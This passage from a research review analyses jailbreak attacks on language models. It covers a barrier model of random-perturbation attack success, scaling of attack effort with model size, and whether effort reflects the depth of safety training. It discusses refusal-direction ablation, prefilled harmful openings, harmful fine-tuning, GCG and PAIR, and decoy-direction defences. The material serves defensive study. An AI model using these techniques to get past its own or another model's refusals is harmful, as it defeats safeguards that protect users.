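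### Biroli's barrier model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates how safe a request is to begin with from how much random alterations weaken that safety. In each attempt, the attacker alters the request at random and samples an answer. Most of the experiments added random noise to the request's embeddings, while one altered its letters. The chance that an attempt succeeds is

$$p = \min\left(1,\; e^{-a-h/T}\right)$$

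The terms are as follows:

- $a$ is the request's baseline safety, which is the same for every alteration. If $h$ were zero, the chance of success would be $e^{-a}$.
- $h$ is an extra barrier that depends on the alteration. Biroli assumes that it follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. Its average is $1/b$, where $b$ is the request's susceptibility to alteration.
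- $T$ is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. Raising it lowers the second barrier but not the first.
- The minimum stops the probability from exceeding 1, which could otherwise happen when $a$ is negative.

Across requests, both $a$ and the logarithm of $b$ are assumed to follow bell curves. Five numbers therefore describe a whole model: the mean and spread of each quantity, and the correlation between them.

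The formula comes from the physics of particles escaping over an energy barrier. Any probability can be written as $e^{-x}$ for some number $x$, so the existence of a barrier isn't a finding. The testable claims are how the barriers vary between requests and alterations, and how temperature affects them.

Averaging over alterations gives the chance that a new attempt at a particular request succeeds:

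$$\bar{p} = e^{-a}\,\frac{bT}{1+bT}, \qquad E = -\ln \bar{p}$$

$E$ is the request's effective barrier, and the average number of attempts it takes is $1/\bar{p} = e^{E}$.

### A worked example

For the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, the average $a$ is 2.14 and a typical $b$ is about 0.12. At a temperature of 1, $e^{-2.14}$, or about 12%, of attempts would succeed with the baseline alone. The alterations multiply this by 0.12/1.12, or about 0.11, which lowers the success rate to about 1.3%.

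With the variation between requests included, the average effective barrier is 4.40, so a typical request takes about $e^{4.40}$, or 80, attempts. The standard deviation is 1.76. A request one standard deviation harder than average has a barrier of 6.16 and takes about 470 attempts, while one that is one standard deviation easier takes about 14. Half of all requests need fewer than about 80 attempts, but the mean is about 380 because the hard requests raise it. The searches by Xiu and colleagues show the same kind of gap between the median and the mean.

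Models with similar effective barriers can be hard to attack for different reasons. The average barrier is 3.03 for Gemma 2 9B and 2.75 for Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma, most of the barrier comes from baseline safety, so even a favourable alteration of a typical request succeeds only about 7% of the time. On Llama, a favourable alteration succeeds about 63% of the time, but most alterations are much less effective. Baseline safety plays a role similar to that of refusal connectivity, although Biroli estimates it from success rates rather than activations.

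### Tests of the model

Biroli fitted the five numbers using up to 100 alterations per request, then predicted what share of 400 requests would remain unbroken after up to 10,000 alterations. On the 3B and 7B chat versions of Qwen2.5, these predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average. Predictions from the beta distribution that Feng and colleagues use were off by factors of about 1.6 and 1.9.

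The two approaches make different predictions for the hardest requests. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts has the same proportional effect, while the barrier model predicts that this effect grows with the number of attempts. The measurements showed this growth, but when only a few requests remain, the curve mostly reflects those particular requests, so it can't show what would happen with a much larger set.

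The model also predicted success at four temperatures that Biroli hadn't used to fit it. Its errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a version in which temperature acted on both barriers. This supports separating $a$ from $h$, but the test used only Qwen2.5 3B and 100 requests.

In another test, Biroli fitted the model to half of the requests and used it to predict results for the other half. With strict judging, the predicted share of unbroken requests was off by a factor of about 1.05 to 1.2. With a more lenient judge on Qwen2.5 3B, the error rose to a factor of almost 3, because one or two requests largely determined the results at large numbers of attempts.

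### The link to activations

If an alteration sets the height of the second barrier, its effect should be detectable before the model starts to answer. Biroli trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of each altered request to Qwen2.5 3B. The probe predicted whether an alteration would work better or worse than others for the same request, and explained 69% of the variation on requests it hadn't seen. In all five models tested, such probes explained none of the variation at the embedding layer and worked best 80% to 95% of the way through the network. On Gemma, the best probe explained only 19%, partly because there was little measurable variation.

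Biroli then tested causation on 30 requests by shifting the random noise slightly in a direction that moved the probe's reading. A shift that should lower the barrier raised the success rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, and the opposite shift cut it to 2.2%. Larger shifts in random directions left the success rate at about 6%.

Directly shifting the activation along the probe's direction also changed the success rate, but a shift as large as alterations normally produce had only about a thirtieth of the expected effect. The probe therefore tracks a change that affects the success rate, but most of that effect must come from other parts of the activations.

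### What the barriers don't measure

Effective barriers can't be compared directly across models, because Biroli adjusted the noise strength for each model, aiming for the median request to succeed in 1% to 5% of attempts. That target alone puts a typical barrier between $-\ln 0.05 = 3.0$ and $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$. On Qwen2.5 3B, raising the noise from the weakest level tested to the strongest lowered the average barrier from 6.77 to 3.18, or from about 870 attempts to 24.

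The base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B are an exception. Both received the same noise, so the difference between them does reflect training. The base model's average barrier was 0.72, equivalent to about two attempts, while the chat version's was equivalent to about 80 attempts.

The number of attempts also depends on the judge. When a stricter judge scored the same answers from the 7B chat model, the model's average barrier rose from 4.40 to 6.07, or from about 80 attempts to 430. On the 3B model, a human check found that only 14% of the answers flagged by the lenient judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the strict judge. The 80 attempts are therefore better read as the effort needed to get an answer that the lenient judge flags, which may not be harmful.

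Biroli excludes step-by-step searches such as GCG because the model requires every alteration to be an independent draw from the same distribution, and each GCG step builds on the last. Eighty random attempts therefore can't be converted into a number of GCG steps.

### Are larger models harder to jailbreak?

Several studies have found that attacks succeed less often on larger models. Cakar and colleagues ran their relaxed search on Google's Gemma 3 models and got success rates of 57.7% at 1 billion parameters, 33.6% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion. They suggest that larger models may spread refusal over more dimensions, but they didn't measure this in Gemma.

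A short search could produce the same decline. The team had limited computing power, and their method is harder to optimize with Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, about twice the size of Llama 3's. All the Gemma 3 models share this vocabulary, so it can't explain the decline by itself, but it may have made the search too weak to succeed on the larger models.

Tan and colleagues also found that GCG succeeded less often on a larger model. Its success rate was only 4.0% on GPT-OSS 20B, compared with about 40% or more on the much smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. These models come from three different developers, so they differ in training as well as size. Success rates on the two smaller models differed by 23 percentage points on a standard set of harmful requests but by less than 3 on requests for harmful code.

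Other comparisons show no consistent relationship between model size and attack success. Across seven models, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between size and success rate, but a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on Mistral 7B, compared with 30.8% on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

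The mean number of rounds that Xiu and colleagues recorded allows comparisons within a family:

| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Mean rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 1.95, 3.21, 4.21, 8.03, 17.36, 55.61 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 2.24, 4.58, 10.13, 7.92, 8.55, 11.28 |
| Granite 4.1 | 3, 8, 30 | 12.92, 13.78, 19.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 7, 14, 32 | 2.05, 24.12, 6.14 |

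The paper's main text says that larger models generally take more rounds, while its appendix says that size predicts effort poorly within families. The table partly supports both. The largest model took more rounds than the smallest in all four families, but the models in between were often out of order. Effort rose steadily with size in both Qwen2.5 and Granite, although the appendix says it did so only in Qwen2.5. Size explains even less across families. Among 11 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, mean effort ranged from 1.59 rounds for Llama 3.1 8B to 55.35 for Gemma 7B.

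Much of the clearest evidence that larger models are harder to jailbreak comes from one family, Qwen2.5. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found that its chat versions became steadily more resistant to GCG from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG's success rate fell from 99% at 0.5 billion parameters to 73% at 7 billion. The computation needed to jailbreak half of the requests rose 20-fold, but most of that increase comes from running a model 15 times as large. Their runs lasted at most ten steps, so they measured only the start of a normal GCG search.

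Howe and colleagues found no such consistency in text classifiers they trained, which had no safety training. On film reviews, GCG's success rate fell from almost 100% on the smallest model to below 20% on the largest. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. They suggest that the Qwen2.5 chat models show a clearer trend because larger models learn more from each example of safety training. If so, larger models are harder to attack mainly because safety training works better on them.

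### Models of the same size

Comparing versions of one model removes the effect of size. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. GCG succeeded on every request to the base model within ten steps. Fine-tuning on examples lowered its success rate to 31%, but preference training raised it to 52%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 54%.

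The two MiMo models also share a base, and the one trained with reinforcement learning took about three times as many rounds on average. Part of that difference comes from one request that took 926 rounds. Without each model's hardest request, the means are 3.4 and 7.7, a ratio of just over two.

Safety training can make a model harder to jailbreak with one attack and easier with another. After additional safety training, PAIR's success rate on Qwen3 4B fell from 98% to 75%, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. The training used adversarial requests in ordinary language, which resemble PAIR's rewrites much more than GCG's strings of tokens.

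## Whether attack effort measures the depth of safety training

If a model takes a lot of effort to jailbreak, it is tempting to conclude that its safety training goes deep. But "deep" can mean at least four things, and a model can be deep in one sense and shallow in another:

- Token depth is how far into an answer safety training changes what the model writes.
- Directional depth is how many directions in activation space carry refusal.
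- Weight depth is how large a change to the weights it takes to remove refusal.
- Breadth is how many different wordings of a harmful request the model still refuses.

Each of these suggests a prediction about attack effort. Researchers have mostly tested these predictions indirectly, because they usually report success rates for a fixed budget rather than the effort each success took.

### Token depth

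A harmful answer needs both a harmful opening and a harmful continuation. If $h_1$ is the first token of such an answer and $h_{>1}$ is the rest, its probability for a request $x$ is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\;P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Safety training can make the product tiny by lowering only the first factor. Suppose a model without safety training has probabilities of 0.8 for the opening and 0.7 for the continuation. If training cuts the first to 0.001, the product falls from 0.56 to 0.0007, but an attack that restores the opening's probability to 0.8 returns the product to 0.56. If training had also cut the continuation's probability to 0.01, the same attack would raise the product only to 0.008.

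Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training in current models mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, a shortcut they called shallow safety alignment. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B with their pretrained versions, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. On a set of harmful answers, each model's two versions differed far more in their predictions for the first few tokens than for later ones.

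They also showed that a refusal's opening words can prevent most harmful answers even without safety training. The pretrained Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned in pretraining that text beginning this way rarely goes on to help.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theory of why safety training stops at the first few tokens. If the pretrained model already tends to continue whatever it has begun, training only has to make those tokens a refusal, and the model will continue refusing in the rest of the response.

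If token depth affects attack effort, deepening a model's training should make suffix searches fail more often. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2 to return to a refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The table gives attack success rates before and after this training.

| Attack on Llama-2 7B | Original | Deepened |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
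| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The prediction holds here, with the same model and search before and after. But GCG only tries to make a compliant opening likely, and the deepened model has learned to recover from such openings. Some of GCG's new failures may therefore come from its objective, and an attack that scored whole answers might lose less effectiveness. Half of the added safety examples were ordinary refusals with no harmful opening, so more ordinary refusal training may explain part of the gain.

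The best follow-up, *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025), found limits to the added depth by testing much longer harmful openings. After a 500-token opening, the original Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on four sets of requests, while a version deepened by Qi and colleagues' method refused 47% to 61% of the time. The paper concludes that this training moves the point of failure further into the answer without removing it. The training helped Gemma 2 against GCG but not against AutoDAN, which writes readable prompts and succeeded on 94% of requests to the deepened model and 92% to the original.

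Zhang and colleagues also found that the original models could still refuse late in an answer. After 500 tokens of harmful text, they inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and Gemma 2 refused 79% to 94% of the time. The model seems to represent how harmful its answer is, but this information seems to affect refusal mainly at the template tokens, where the start of the answer is normally determined.

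Other training methods also reach further into the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method at positions 20 to 100, and it resisted supplied openings better. However, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as concentrated in the first few tokens.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the success of GCG and similar attacks to incomplete training at later positions. Incomplete training may explain why a compliant opening is such a useful target, but not why some models are much harder to attack than others. Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 both have shallow safety training by these tests, yet Xiu and colleagues needed far more rounds on Gemma 7B than on Llama 3.1 8B.

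### Stable rank and directional depth

If refusal depends on many directions, a suffix might have to suppress all of them, which should take more effort. Testing this requires a way to count directions that gives little weight to the minor ones. Labunets used stable rank for this in August 2026. For a matrix $M$ with one row per prompt and singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, it is

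$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank is the total squared length of the rows divided by the most that any single direction captures of that total. Suppose there are four rows of length 2, so the total is 16. If all four are (2, 0), one direction captures all 16 and the stable rank is 16/16 = 1. If two are (2, 0) and two are (0, 2), no direction captures more than 8 and the stable rank is 16/8 = 2. If three are (2, 0) and one is (0, 2), the stable rank is 16/12, or about 1.33.

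In the main measurement, each row was a harmful prompt's activation minus the average activation for harmless prompts. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open chat model, the stable rank was only about 1 to 3 across sets of 60 prompts.

Labunets traces this concentration to how refusals begin. During training, the loss on the first token of a refusal pulls the last layer's activation towards the output vector for that token. If every refusal begins with "I", every example pulls the activation in much the same direction. The stable rank of the first tokens themselves is exactly 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1.25 if eight in ten refusals begin with "I", and 5 if refusals begin equally often with each of five words.

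One experiment compared nine sets of 80 harmful prompts on the same model. In the training data, the refusals for each set began with between 1 and 16 different tokens. Sets with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and after a single direction was ablated, the model was less harmful on them than on the others. But the sets contained different prompts, so something other than the openings could have caused these differences.

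A second experiment avoided this problem by using the same 40 harmless chemistry questions throughout. Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse them, training each copy on refusals that began with one of 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens. The copies were compared at the point when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings again raised the stable rank and made ablation less effective. When Labunets followed two of the copies through training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

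This is good evidence that the wording of refusals can shape their geometry, at least in one small model. But the study tested ablating only one direction, and a model that resists this may still stop refusing when several are removed.

The study did not test adversarial suffixes, and Labunets leaves open whether a higher rank makes other kinds of jailbreak harder to optimize. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because GCG's loss depends only on the probability of the compliant opening. A suffix that makes this opening likely leaves less probability for every refusal, whether the refusals all start with the same word or with sixteen different ones.

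### Ablation and suffixes on the same models

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) measured both kinds of resistance on versions of Llama-3 8B with different defences. The table gives success rates averaged over three judges. PAIR, which rewrites the request, tests breadth. The last row shows the paper's own defence, which hides the refusal direction without retraining the model.

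| Defence | Ablation of one direction | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 27.7% | 55.1% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| LAT | 6.8% | 8.0% | 34.6% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 30.6% | 30.0% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 0.6% | 38.8% |
| Triplet | 18.1% | 0.4% | 39.8% |
| Triplet-Adv | 7.7% | 22.2% | 43.6% |
| Decoy directions | 1.8% | 1.7% | 37.5% |

Five of the six retrained models resisted both ablation and GCG better than the original. But among the six, the models that best resisted ablation were not the ones that best resisted GCG. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.31, although six models are too few to rule out a moderate positive relationship.

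ReFAT, which trains a model against attacks on its refusal direction, cut the success rate of ablation from 85.1% to 4.4%, but GCG succeeded slightly more often than it did on the undefended model. Triplet was the easiest of the six to ablate and the hardest to attack with GCG.

Some of these rates also reflect how the models behave without an attack. The LAT model answered only 20.8% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so it resists attacks partly by refusing too much. Triplet-Adv complied with 25.6% of harmful requests without any attack, so its GCG figure may include only requests it would have answered anyway.

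In the Qwen3 family, Winninger found that ablating one direction worked much less well on the 8B and 14B models than on the 4B model. If directional depth raised attack effort, the two larger models should also have been harder to attack. But Xiu and colleagues needed slightly fewer rounds on average to attack them than to attack the 4B model. These averages don't support the prediction, although a few difficult requests can dominate them.

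### Weight depth

If a small change to a model's weights removes refusal, that doesn't mean a small change to the input will too. Qi and colleagues found that six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama-2 7B's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, but suffix searches on the same model often fail after hundreds of steps.

The contrast is less surprising given that a training step and a search step have little in common. Fine-tuning adjusts billions of weights by small amounts, so its gradients, unlike GCG's, accurately predict the effect of each step.

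Weight depth seems linked to token depth. The six fine-tuning steps changed the model's predictions most at the start of its answers. When Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the first five tokens, the rate of harmful answers rose only to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

Even so, a model can become harder to attack with suffixes without its refusal becoming durable. The deepened Gemma 2 resisted GCG better than the original, but Zhang and colleagues found that 50 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions undid most of the added depth. When the model was given 100 tokens of a harmful answer, its refusal rate was 90% before the fine-tuning and 10% after.

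Qi and colleagues found that their deepened Llama-2 withstood fine-tuning on harmless data better than the original. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding, because Qi and colleagues tested ordinary harmful requests, while Zhang and colleagues tested answers that had already begun harmfully. A model may lose the ability to recover partway through an answer more easily than the ability to refuse at the start.

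### Breadth

A model that refuses a request regardless of wording should be hard to jailbreak by rewording. It is less clear whether the model should also resist gibberish suffixes, since adding one is very different from rewording the request.

The evidence suggests that resistance to GCG and resistance to PAIR are largely separate. Across the six retrained versions of Llama-3, the rank correlation between the two attacks' success rates is −0.37. The ReFAT model was the hardest of the six to jailbreak with PAIR and the easiest with GCG. GCG's success rate was below 1% on two of the models, while PAIR's was at least 30% on all six. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that attacks like PAIR get around refusal by changing a request's apparent meaning, which defences built around the refusal direction do little to prevent.

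The effort that one kind of attack needs is therefore a poor measure of breadth. Prateek Mittal, who worked on the 2024 study with Qi, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep alignment is necessary for stronger defences but not sufficient.

### The case that effort tracks depth

Models differ in vocabulary, size and pretraining as well as safety training, so comparisons across models could hide a real relationship between attack effort and safety training. Comparing versions of a single model is fairer, and several of these comparisons link effort to training. GCG became less successful when Qi and colleagues deepened Llama-2's safety training and when developers trained Llama-3 to ignore injected instructions. In both cases, the search was the same before and after, so the added training must have made the difference.

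A plausible mechanism also connects the depth of safety training to attack effort. If training moves harmful requests further along the refusal direction, a suffix has to push them further back, so finding one that works should take more optimization.

This supports only the claim that some kinds of safety training increase the effort that some attacks need. The relationship can also reverse. When Ehghaghi and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 4B, GCG succeeded more often on the one with extra safety training. Even where training clearly raises effort, the increase doesn't show which kind of depth caused it, or whether any did, because a lower starting probability for the compliant opening could be enough to cause it.

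### The argument from Llama-2

Llama-2 is the main counterexample to treating effort as a measure of depth. It resists suffix searches better than many models of its size, but it stops refusing most harmful requests when researchers ablate one direction and use no system prompt. This should not happen if high effort implied that refusal was spread over many directions.

This argument depends on the system prompt. With its default prompt, Llama-2 7B resisted ablation even better than it resisted GCG, so it looks robust to both and the contradiction disappears. Cakar and colleagues' short searches partly support the original argument, because no suffix obtained nearly as much harmful content from Llama-2 as ablation did.

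Besides ablation, two measures that don't involve the refusal direction also show that Llama-2's safety training is shallow. Six training steps remove most of its refusals, and supplying five tokens of a harmful answer defeats it on 42.1% of requests. Yet a direct search for a suffix can take hundreds of steps, even though working suffixes exist for nearly all the requests that Wang and colleagues tried. They found these suffixes by using a chain of weakened models.

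A model can be easy to jailbreak by ablation but hard to jailbreak by token search. Suppose model A refuses when its activation's component along one direction is above 2, and a harmful request starts at 10. Model B refuses when its component along either of two directions is above 2, and the same request starts at 3 on both. Each good token change lowers one component by 0.5.

| | Model A | Model B |
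|---|---|---|
| Directions that must be ablated | 1 | 2 |
| Good token changes needed | 16 | 4 |

Model B has greater directional depth than model A, but attacking it takes a quarter as many token changes. Attack effort depends on how far the request is from compliance, how far each change can move it, and how easily the search finds good changes. The number of directions determines none of these. Llama-2 may resemble model A more than model B, but nobody has measured these distances in a way that allows comparison between models.

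### Gradient masking

Research on image classifiers has documented attacks that fail even though the model is still vulnerable. One cause is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients give an attacker no useful information. Suppose a model rounds its input $x$ to the nearest whole number before computing a loss of $(\text{round}(x) - 1)^2$. At $x = 0.2$ the loss is 1 and the slope is zero, so gradient descent doesn't move. But the loss is 0 at $x = 0.6$, and an attacker who tried a few random values would soon find such a point.

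Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made the problem widely known in 2018 with *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine recent defences for image classifiers and found that seven depended on this kind of effect. They then designed attacks to get around it, which broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

When gradients are masked, attacks that don't use them may do as well as or better than attacks that do, and adversarial inputs found on an unprotected model may work on the protected one. Llama-2 doesn't show the first of these signs. GCG, which uses gradients, beat random substitution on Llama-2, and the model's gradients were no worse than those of weakly trained Vicuna, so there is little evidence that safety training made them less informative.

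Llama-2 does show something like the second sign, because suffixes from weakened versions gave Wang and colleagues a good starting point for attacking the original. But their chain worked just as well without gradients, so it can't have succeeded by getting around masked gradients. In both cases, though, a failed search doesn't show that no successful attack exists.

### Decoy directions

Defenders can also distort the difference in means that attackers use to find the refusal direction. Muhamed and colleagues add a large decoy signal to the difference, at right angles to the refusal direction, so that ablation mostly removes the decoy.

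They do this by rewriting a few little-used neurons. Each one reads the activation's component along the refusal direction, $a$, and writes to a decoy direction $u$. When $a$ is large and positive, the neuron adds approximately

$$s\,\beta\,a^2\,u$$

where $s$ and $\beta$ set the strength. Because $a$ is squared, harmful prompts get a much larger decoy than harmless ones. Suppose $s\beta = 3$ and the average $a$ is 3 for harmful prompts and 0.5 for harmless ones. The two groups then differ by 2.5 along the refusal direction and by about 26 along the decoy. The estimated direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with the real one, so ablating it removes about 1% of an activation that lies purely along the refusal direction.

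The paper proves that strong enough decoys keep this overlap small. This doesn't guarantee that refusal survives, because an activation that contains the refusal signal and the decoy in the same proportion as the estimated direction would lose both. Testing is therefore needed to determine how well the defence works.

On Llama-3 8B, the decoys cut the success rate of ordinary ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. Randomly chosen decoys reduced it only to 72.3%, so most of the reduction came from optimizing the decoys. When an attacker re-estimated the direction after each ablation, up to eight times, the success rate reached 65%, even against a version of the defence designed to resist removal of several directions. The repeated ablation also lowered the model's score on a conversation benchmark to 5.82, compared with 7.89 for the original Llama-3.

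Against ablation, this defence is close to gradient masking. The attacker's measurement fails, but the refusal direction is still there, and an attacker who adapts recovers much of the lost success. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge this and present the defence as a way to make an attack take more effort. The same procedure also reached success rates of 58% to 75% against three of the retrained models. A low success rate for a single ablation can therefore make the safety training of any of these models look deeper than it is.

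The effect on suffixes is harder to explain this way. The decoys lowered GCG's success rate from 27.7% to 1.7%, even though it never estimates a refusal direction. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that the rewritten neurons put some refusal-related signal back into the activations, which would make refusal harder to suppress. The rewritten neurons could also have made the loss harder to search without making working suffixes any rarer. Testing suffixes from the undefended model on the defended one would help decide between these explanations. If many still worked, the decoys would mainly be obstructing the search.
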